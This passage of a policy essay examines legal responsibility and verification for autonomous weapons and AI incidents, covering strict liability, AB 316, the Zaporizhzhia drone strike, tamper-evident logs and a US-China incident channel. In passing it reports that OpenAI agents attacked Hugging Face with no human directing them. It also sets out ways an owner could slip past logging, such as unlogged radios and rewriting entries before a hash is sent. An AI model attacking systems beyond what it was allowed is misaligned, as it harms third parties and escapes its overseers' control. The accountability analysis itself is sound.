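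Under strict responsibility, a party answers for the harm its system does, whatever the cause and however careful the party was. The legal scholars Yaël Ronen (2009) and Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposed versions that cover serious violations of the laws of war. States have not adopted them.

Suppose the drone's navigation drifted under jamming, and its owner had tested it in clear weather with no jammer nearby:

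| Standard | What the owner must show | Likely result for the depot strike |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith and objective reasonableness | It tested the drone as a sensible government would | Uncertain; it depends on how common jamming was near the border |
| Abundance of caution | It also tried hard to make the drone fail | The owner loses, because it never tested the drone against jamming |
| Strict responsibility | Nothing; care does not matter | The owner answers for the harm |

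Under the two care-based standards, who has the burden of proof may matter more than how the standard is worded. If the depot's owners must prove carelessness, the government that launched the drone can win by keeping its test reports secret, but it loses by doing so if it must prove that it was careful. The strong argument for putting the burden on the government is that it has the evidence. However, international courts have no uniform rule on burdens of proof.

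International law has a precedent for helping a victim that cannot get the evidence. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. The court said that a victim may rely more freely on inference when another state controls the territory where the evidence lies, provided the inferences leave no reasonable doubt. A victim could make the same argument about a state that controls a drone's software records.

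Putting the burden of proof on the owner can also be unfair. An honest navy may refuse to publish its targeting software because an enemy could use it to deceive the weapons, and the navy would then lose a case it might have won with that evidence.

### Putting a person on trial

A state can be responsible even if no individual has committed a crime. Criminal courts have to establish what a particular person did and knew, so they are poorly suited to incidents whose cause is unknown.

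The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons do not create a new accountability gap. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose missile unexpectedly malfunctions. On this view, the lack of accountability counts against autonomous weapons only if they make it worse. Bo (2025) replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that we should not accept the existing gap as inevitable. She also rejects the comparison between human and machine errors, because people choose the training data and the target profiles, and software then influences what commanders decide.

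Bo's strongest point is that the word "mistake" can hide failures by a whole organisation. An analyst can blame the intelligence, the commander can blame the analyst, and each can believe that someone else was at fault. Adding software gives them more things to blame. She expects prosecutors to rely less on proof that someone meant to hit civilians, and more on proof that they knew the risk or failed to supervise the weapon. When she wrote the article, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

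This approach could sometimes work when the cause of a strike remains unknown. If a commander had read a report that the drone misidentified one lorry in five and sent it over a town anyway, a prosecutor could prove what the commander knew without proving why the drone chose the lorry it hit. But Bo and colleagues say that lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Bo also warns that courts might blame the nearest operator, who would become a moral crumple zone.

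### Paying whatever the cause

Strict responsibility avoids most of these questions. The depot's owners would have to show only that the drone was their neighbour's and that it did the damage. The neighbour could still say that the software had failed, but it would owe the same compensation.

In January 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Under the space liability convention, Canada did not have to show what had gone wrong. It claimed about C$6 million, mostly for the cost of finding the radioactive debris, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. This was an easier case than a drone strike because nobody thought the Soviet Union had aimed the satellite at Canada.

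Strict responsibility is a good way to compensate victims, and it also rewards care. Suppose each incident costs the government that owns the system $100 million. Reducing the yearly chance of an incident from 10 to 2 percent would save that government $8 million a year on average, so it has a reason to spend up to that much each year on testing.

It is less reliable as a way to deter cheating. If every incident costs P, a violator expects to pay aP a year and a compliant government mP, where a and m are their yearly chances of an incident, as in the patrol-boat example. Cheating therefore adds only:

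(a − m)P

The table holds a at 0.10. Its last two columns show how high P would have to be to deter a government that gains $20 million a year by cheating, and what that would cost a government that doesn't cheat.

| m | Extra yearly cost of cheating, if P is $100 million | P needed to deter the cheat | Average yearly cost to a compliant government at that P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $8 million | $250 million | $5 million |
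| 0.05 | $5 million | $400 million | $20 million |
| 0.09 | $1 million | $2 billion | $180 million |
| 0.10 | Nothing | No amount is enough | – |

Raising the payment works fairly well when compliant governments' machines are reliable, but it makes no sense when those machines are nearly as dangerous as the violators'. Few governments would join a treaty that cost them $180 million a year to stop someone else from gaining $20 million.

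The last row assumes that violators cause no more incidents than anyone else. If they also order attacks, so that a is about 0.18 when m is 0.10, cheating once again costs about $8 million. Strict responsibility can therefore deter ordered attacks even when machines are unreliable, because violators must pay for each extra attack.

Hidden violations that don't raise the incident rate are much harder to deter. Suppose a navy secretly lets its boats fire without a person's approval, and the software makes mistakes exactly as often as the operators did. The navy breaks the rule every day, but strict responsibility costs it nothing extra. If the software makes fewer mistakes, cheating saves the navy money. When a is 0.01 and m is 0.02, it saves $1 million a year. People who care only about the number of accidents might welcome that result, but those who wanted the rule because they think a person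 should make such decisions, or because they fear a rare but enormous failure, would not.

A treaty could add an extra penalty for violations that investigators prove. Suppose the penalty is $500 million, and investigators can prove a violation after one in five of a violator's incidents and never wrongly convict a compliant government. If a is 0.10, the penalty adds $10 million a year to the expected cost of cheating, even when m is also 0.10. The victim would receive its ordinary compensation whether or not investigators proved a violation.

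### What automatic payment can encourage

Strict responsibility makes innocent parties pay. In the patrol-boat example with m at 0.02, compliant governments cause 1.6 of the 3.6 incidents expected each year. They might accept paying for those incidents as a cost of using dangerous machines, much as drivers accept insurance premiums, if the payment covers the damage and implies no guilt. They would have much stronger grounds for complaint if the victim treated every payment as a confession and imposed sanctions as well.

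A government that deliberately sinks a rival's survey ship might also like this arrangement. If the sinking is worth $300 million to it, it may gladly pay $100 million and treat the matter as closed. Payment should therefore not stop the victim from investigating, or from demanding more if it later finds that the sinking was ordered.

Automatic payments also discourage governments from reporting incidents. Suppose a drone damages an unattended pipeline at sea, and there is a 30 percent chance that anyone will trace the damage to its owner. Reporting the incident costs the owner $100 million, while concealing it costs $30 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, a treaty would have to charge less than $30 million for a reported incident or more than about $333 million for a concealed one that is traced. The first option undercompensates the victim, and the second also punishes an owner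 that didn't know where its drone had gone.

Owners would also have to worry about staged accidents. If Ukraine had to pay for every stray drone that did damage in the Baltic states, Russia could make it pay heavily by jamming drones headed for Russian ports. A government could even lure a rival's drone into its own territory and claim compensation for damage to a worthless building.

Under the space convention, a launching state can escape some or all of its liability if it proves that the claimant caused the damage on purpose or through gross negligence. That would deal with the worthless building, but not with interference by a third country. A treaty on autonomous weapons could make the saboteur reimburse the owner after the owner had paid the victim. The people whose fuel tanks burned would then get their money quickly, and the owner, which has the drone's records, would have to prove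 the sabotage. But each exception brings back the question of cause that strict responsibility was meant to avoid, and a violator can claim sabotage as easily as a malfunction.

### When a company's software did it

Companies that use AI face a similar question in domestic courts. In California, AB 316, a state law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously.

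Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove a case under ordinary law, which often means showing that the defendant was careless. The law does not impose strict liability, and defendants can still use other defences and present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault.

OpenAI said no human had directed its agents' actions in the attack on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence, but Hugging Face would still have to show that it suffered a loss for which OpenAI was legally at fault. The warnings that OpenAI staff had seen in May and early July would help show that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face's security was poor.

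Under AB 316, a company that had secretly told its agents to steal a rival's data could not defend itself by saying that the agents had acted alone. But it could still falsely claim that an intruder had changed their instructions, because the law allows a defendant to blame somebody else. The rival would then need the agents' records to refute that claim.

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a bolder argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

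Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from an agent or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", taking it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

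The ruling resembles Article 7 in that Air Canada could not avoid liability by showing that the chatbot had departed from the airline's policy. But it came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. It also rested on negligence, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with a better record of testing might have won.

The facts were also unusually clear because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, he might have had to rely on the airline's own records to prove what its chatbot had told him.

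## Records, forensics and notices that can show what happened

Unlike Moffatt, who had a screenshot, the victim of an autonomous weapon usually has only wreckage, which may not be readable. Some of the wreckage was readable after a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### What investigators read in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit its wall and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators concluded that no pilot had been flying it.

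Investigators had four main clues. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Air-defence crews detected no radio signals from the group. The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's memory was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drones used for navigation and the code that showed what they had been trained to attack, such as propane tanks.

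Each of the four clues could have had another explanation:

| Clue | What it makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna | A pilot steering by radio | A drone flying to fixed coordinates |
| No radio signals | A pilot steering by radio | Fixed coordinates, or a signal that the receivers could not pick up |
| Onboard computer | A drone that can only follow coordinates | Navigation by landmarks, or software that tracks a target a pilot has picked |
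| Target-recognition code | A computer used only for navigation | Code that somebody loaded but did not switch on |

A drone that seems radio-silent may be sending signals that listeners lack the equipment to pick up. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* reports that newer drones in Russia's Molniya family, cheap aircraft made of plywood and foam, send digital data, which equipment for intercepting analogue video cannot detect. Antennas can also be hard to recognise. UNN's *Mysterious devices discovered on Russian "Molniya-2" drones* describes flat devices that some people took for satellite terminals. An adviser to Ukraine's president disagreed, partly because plastic cable ties had bent some of the devices, and such bending could damage an ordinary satellite antenna. He thought the drones were probably flying autonomously.

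CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Ukrainian analysts had used similar reasoning to assess an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, from its missing communication parts, its computer and its behaviour in flight. In Zaporizhzhia, the code provided much stronger evidence, and if the officials read it correctly, no pilot chose the final target.

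The public mostly has to take their word for that, and they work for a government at war with Russia. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' model. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

### What the code could not show

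The Russian commanders evidently meant to attack a petrol station, since operators had programmed the drone to fly to one, but the code could not show why. They might have believed that the station supplied the army, wanted a convenient place to test their software, or wanted to frighten civilians. Local officials say that Russia's tests have also targeted military recruitment centres. Kramer reports that Russia's reasons for choosing these targets are unclear.

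The strike also had several causes. Somebody ordered an attack on the station, somebody set the software to look for a type of object, and then the drone failed to clear a building. A Russian spokesman who called the deaths at the apartment building an accident could be right about the crash, but would still have to explain the order and the software setting.

Even the claim that this was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. The UN experts' September 2026 definition excludes attacks in which the planners choose the specific target and the timing. The planners chose the target if it was the petrol station, but the software chose it if it was a propane tank. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* takes the second view and describes the operators as sending the drone to an area without designating a target.

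Encryption could have hidden the code from Zaporizhzhia, which was the most useful evidence. Investigators would still have had the missing antenna, the radio silence and the computer, but these would also fit a drone that used its computer only for navigation. A drone that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that tracks a target picked by a pilot, as Hindustan Times notes. A treaty that banned only drones that pick their own targets would therefore depend on evidence like that code.

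Investigators may not find readable code again, because Russia now knows what Ukraine learned from that code and can easily encrypt a computer's memory. Encryption would not prove guilt, since any army has good reason to stop an enemy from reading its targeting software.

### The unanswered question in Libya

An earlier case shows how little investigators can conclude without such code. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces in Libya the year before. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said users had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

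The panel had not said that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time, but several newspapers read the passage that way. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage with an analysis from The Verge, which points out that the quadcopters could work offline but nobody knew whether they had done so in these attacks. Piloted drones, missiles and howitzers were also in use, so it was hard to tell which weapon had caused which casualties.

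Experts read the same passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, said the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but "we don't necessarily know if it was". Kallenborn also said that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether flying autonomously or under manual control.

Searchers found the remains of a Kargu-2, but it was unclear who had deployed it, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised that the drone's machine-learning software could respond to vehicles and people. After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. These statements did not help much, because a company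 may exaggerate a feature to sell a drone and play it down when the UN asks about it.

### Records that an owner cannot rewrite

Investigators would depend less on luck if owners had to keep reliable records. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to require this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which opposes autonomous weapons. They accepted that inspectors could hardly prove that a weapon had no autonomous mode, since a single software setting might turn one on. They therefore wanted the owner to prove, after a suspicious attack, that a person had ordered it.

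Their system would work like this:

1. The operator's console records what was on the screen, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and codes identifying the operator and commander.
2. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, computes a hash of the record, which is a short digital fingerprint. It stores the hash with the time of the command.
3. The government keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically and collect only the hashes and times.
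4. A second glass box on the weapon detects when it fires. It also stores the hash that the console sends over the control link.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the government shows the record to the treaty organisation, which computes the hash again and compares it with the one it collected.

If the government had changed even one bit of the record, the hashes would not match. The recorded times also matter, because a command sent after the missile had left could not have caused the launch. A launch with no matching command would suggest that the weapon had fired by itself.

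This design seals one attack at a time. A log that joins all its entries together can cover more of what led up to an attack, including software versions, settings and sensor readings. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how to link records in this way in 1991. Each new hash is computed from the fingerprint of the latest entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(fₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, fₙ is the fingerprint of entry n, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash that came before. The log for the depot strike might contain these entries:

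| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 01:10 | Technician loads software version 4.2 |
| 01:25 | Commander sets the search area and target type, with no time limit |
| 01:40 | Drone takes off |
| 02:14 | Satellite and backup navigation disagree by three kilometres |
| 02:31 | Software classifies a tanker lorry as a missile launcher and attacks |

Suppose the drone sent its latest hash to an organisation in Geneva just before impact. The next morning, its owner wants to alter the 01:25 entry to move the edge of the search area back from the border. That would change the entry's fingerprint and every later hash, so the last one would no longer match the copy in Geneva. Deleting the entry would have the same effect. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a false entry that produces the same hash.

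The owner could show investigators only the entries for 01:25 and 02:14 and the fingerprints of the others. The investigators could then compute the final hash without learning which software version the drone carried. They would also see how many entries the owner had withheld, and could ask why.

A fingerprint can reveal the contents of a short entry. If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", anyone with its fingerprint can compute the fingerprints of both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

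### What a log leaves out

The hash in Geneva proves that nobody changed the earlier entries after the organisation received it, but the owner could have changed them before that. If the drone sends a hash every hour, the owner has up to an hour to rewrite the latest entries, and jamming could keep the drone from sending anything. Gubrud and Altmann's inspectors would collect hashes only during visits, so their system works only if nobody can tamper with the glass box between visits.

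A log can also preserve a false entry perfectly. It will record the wrong position if false satellite signals make the drone's reading three kilometres off, and the wrong name if an officer borrows a sergeant's key. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, which is why they wanted a video of the operator's hands. The logged times would at least show that the sergeant had approved an alert every four seconds, but not whether he had thought about any of them.

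The largest gap in these records is a channel that nobody logs. A government could fit a second radio, or keep a few drones that it never registers with the treaty organisation. The glass box on the weapon reduces this risk because it is supposed to detect firing on its own, but it helps only on weapons that the owner has registered and inspectors have checked.

That suits a large aircraft that fires missiles and returns, but it is a poor fit for a Molniya, which costs less than $500 in materials, according to UNIAN, and blows up with any recorder on board. Inspecting thousands of such drones would be expensive, and most of their records would have to be sent by radio before impact, but enemy jamming often leaves these drones without a radio link.

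Checking compliance with different human-control rules also requires different log entries. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a person to decide on every use of force, so their system checks for a command before each shot. If a rule only requires a commander to choose an area, a type of target and a time limit, a shot without its own command doesn't prove a violation, and the most important entry is the one that records those choices.

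### Secrets and refusals

Governments have good reasons not to open these records. A video of an operator's screen reveals how well the sensors work, and an enemy who knows what a drone looks for can try to disguise those targets. In Zaporizhzhia, people have already propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image-recognition software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Access to the exact training images would make confusing the software much easier.

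Gubrud and Altmann argue that the treaty organisation's collection of hashes would be useless to a spy because it would contain only "strings of gibberish". This overlooks the time stamps, which would show anyone who stole the collection how many attacks a government's operators had ordered, and when. A chained log can avoid this if every weapon sends one hash an hour whether or not anything has happened.

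Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that governments might accept some random checks, and argues that the system would be enough to deter the use of fully autonomous weapons. This conclusion seems too confident, since it assumes that governments join, log every weapon and open the records when asked.

An owner's refusal to open its records is stronger evidence of guilt when fewer honest owners would also refuse. Suppose the chance of guilt after an incident is 0.20, and nine in ten violators would refuse. If six in ten honest owners would also refuse, to protect their secrets, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 0.27. If a few neutral experts could instead examine the records in a closed room and publish only their answer, perhaps only two in ten honest owners would refuse. A refusal would then raise the chance of guilt to 0.53, assuming nine in ten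 violators still refused.

A victim that wants refusals to count as evidence should therefore make it safe for an honest owner to cooperate. Demanding the full source code in public undermines this by giving a violator a respectable reason to refuse. A deadline for opening the records would also help, since some of them may be gone after six months of negotiation over access.

### What better evidence is worth

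The patrol-boat example shows how much deterrence such evidence could add. In the hardest case, violators and compliant governments have the same yearly chance of an incident (a = m = 0.10), so punishing every incident does nothing to deter cheating. Suppose again that the share of violators, v, is 0.2 and the penalty, P, is $100 million.

Suppose investigators examine every incident and flag as suspicious 80 percent of those involving violators and 20 percent of those involving honest owners. Among 100 governments, violators account for about two incidents a year and honest owners for about eight. Investigators flag about 1.6 of each, so a flag raises the chance of guilt from 0.20 to 0.50. Without a flag, the chance falls to 0.06, and the victim can reasonably accept the malfunction explanation.

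If the victim punishes only flagged owners, a violator expects to pay $8 million a year and a compliant government $2 million. Cheating now costs $6 million more than complying. If d is the share of violators' incidents that investigators flag, and f is the share of honest owners' incidents that they flag, the extra cost is:

(ad − mf)P

A government that stood to gain $5 million a year by cheating would now comply. Deterring one that stood to gain $20 million would take a penalty of about $333 million, which would cost each compliant government about $6.7 million a year. That cost is high, but without the evidence no penalty would have worked.

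The evidence could also deter a navy from secretly letting its boats fire without approval. Strict responsibility may not deter this, but a log with no approvals would reveal the practice even if the boats caused no extra incidents.

Reducing wrongful flags is particularly useful:

| Violators' incidents flagged | Honest owners' incidents flagged | Chance of guilt after a flag | Extra yearly cost of cheating |
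|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | $6 million |
| 95% | 20% | 0.54 | $7.5 million |
| 80% | 5% | 0.80 | $7.5 million |
| 40% | 20% | 0.33 | $2 million |

The second and third rows deter cheating equally well if the victim punishes after every flag. But a victim that needs to be 75 percent sure before punishing would punish only in the third. In the last row, violators have learned to destroy the evidence in half of their incidents. A victim that needs to be 50 percent sure would then stop punishing, and the $2 million would disappear too.

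These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how often real wreckage or logs would reveal a violation. Some improvements in attribution can even encourage attacks, as the North Korean code snippet showed. But governments can use the calculation to test any proposed record by asking whether it would turn up more often against violators than against honest owners, and whether a violator could get rid of it.

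### Notices between rivals

Forensic work and inspections take days or weeks, so in a crisis the victim may need to hear from the system's owner first. The United States and the Soviet Union promised in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

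The word "unexplained" meant that the country that owned the weapon did not have to know the cause before calling. That country also had to try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. Each country promised to warn the other if its early-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference, and to announce some missile tests in advance. The agreement did not require either country to open its records, so it could speed up an explanation but not prove it.

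The two navies made a more practical agreement in May 1972. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes dangerously. The Incidents at Sea Agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and banned mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. The navies agreed to exchange information about collisions through their attachés and to meet regularly to review how the rules were working.

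These rules helped partly because they made innocent accidents less likely. If careful captains keep their distance, a close pass is stronger evidence of a deliberate threat, just as a sinking is stronger evidence of guilt when honest owners' boats seldom fail. The agreement could not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters. The Soviets had warned the ships first, so it was clear that the collisions were not caused by a steering fault.

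In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement between governments for autonomous systems, which could set out how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. Horowitz and Scharre also discussed marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of some areas. A rule against firing warning shots in reply to jamming, for example, might have stopped the imaginary underwater vehicles from sinking each other after one side jammed the other's sonar.

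An officer can use judgement when a rule does not quite fit, but a navy has to write the rule into an autonomous vehicle's software, and the other navy cannot see whether it has done so. Still, each navy has a reason to comply, because it doesn't want to lose its own vehicles in a pointless fight. If the vehicles keep tamper-evident logs, investigators could also check afterwards which one broke the rule first.

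### When to believe a notice

An owner who calls the victim to say "it was a malfunction" gives no evidence of innocence if a guilty owner could make the same call just as easily. The call can still be useful, because the owner can tell the victim where its other drones are.

A disclosure is more believable when it would cost a violator much more than an honest owner. Suppose that convincing the victim is worth $50 million to the owner, and that opening its records would give away secrets worth $10 million. An honest owner gains $40 million by opening them. A violator also faces an 80 percent chance that investigators will find the order behind the harm and impose a $200 million penalty, so it would lose $160 million on average. Because a violator would refuse, the victim can learn something from whether an owner agrees to open its records.

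Opening the records distinguishes an honest owner from a violator only if investigators are good at finding violations and the secrets in the records are not too valuable. If a violator can clean up its records so that the chance of discovery falls to 10 percent, it gains $15 million on average by opening them, so opening them no longer shows that an owner is honest. If the secrets are worth $60 million, even an honest owner refuses to open its records.

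A prompt disclosure can also be harder to fake. On the first evening, the owner of the depot drone could hand over the planned route, the last position it received and the time of the last radio contact, before it knows what the neighbour's radar recorded or what the police found in the wreckage. An honest owner can copy these figures from its log, but a liar has to invent a flight that agrees with tracks it has not seen. A week later, after the neighbour has published those tracks, the same disclosure would be much weaker evidence.

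An honest owner can respond quickly without guessing at the cause. It can say what it knows and what it is still checking, and send a hash of all its records to an outside party on the night of the incident. The hash reveals no secrets, and it commits the owner to one version of the records before the owner learns what evidence it has to explain. A violator could send a hash too, but it would have only a few hours to decide what to forge.

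A notice can also be only partly true. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, China said it was a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. American officials said it was built for spying, though some later thought the wind might have changed its path. The United States shot it down and tried to arrange a call between the two countries' defence ministers. China declined, so having a line in place did not guarantee an answer.

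### The American and Chinese AI channel

The United States and China announced another line, for AI, in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's description of it as a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government's version uses "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November.

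Just after that month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argued that Washington and Beijing needed a habit of talking before the first crisis. The 1972 agreement supports this argument, because naval officers who met regularly to discuss ordinary near misses had some practice at talking before a serious one.

The channel was still being set up in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the US and China were creating a direct line to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Trump and Xi planned to take the idea further at the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that the real questions were whether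 the text defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

The definition would decide whether the line covered the most important cases. Bessent spoke of incidents involving AI models, which would clearly include an escaped software agent but might not include a patrol boat that rammed a survey ship. The Straits Times also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A promise to notify would not be enough, because the government receiving the call would want the agents' instructions and logs, and perhaps outsiders to read them, as METR's researchers did after the Hugging Face breach.

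The caller might not have those records either. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese AI companies do not currently supply the information an AI safety channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires American companies to report safety incidents to the government, and the White House accord that several companies signed in September sets no deadline for doing so. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the job of supervising them.

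Even a company that wants to help may not yet know whether it was involved. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and Beijing had called on 17 July, an American official could have checked with OpenAI and honestly denied any involvement. Three days later, he would have had to call back and retract the denial. A better first answer would have been that the United States did not know, had told its companies to preserve their logs, and would call again at a fixed time.
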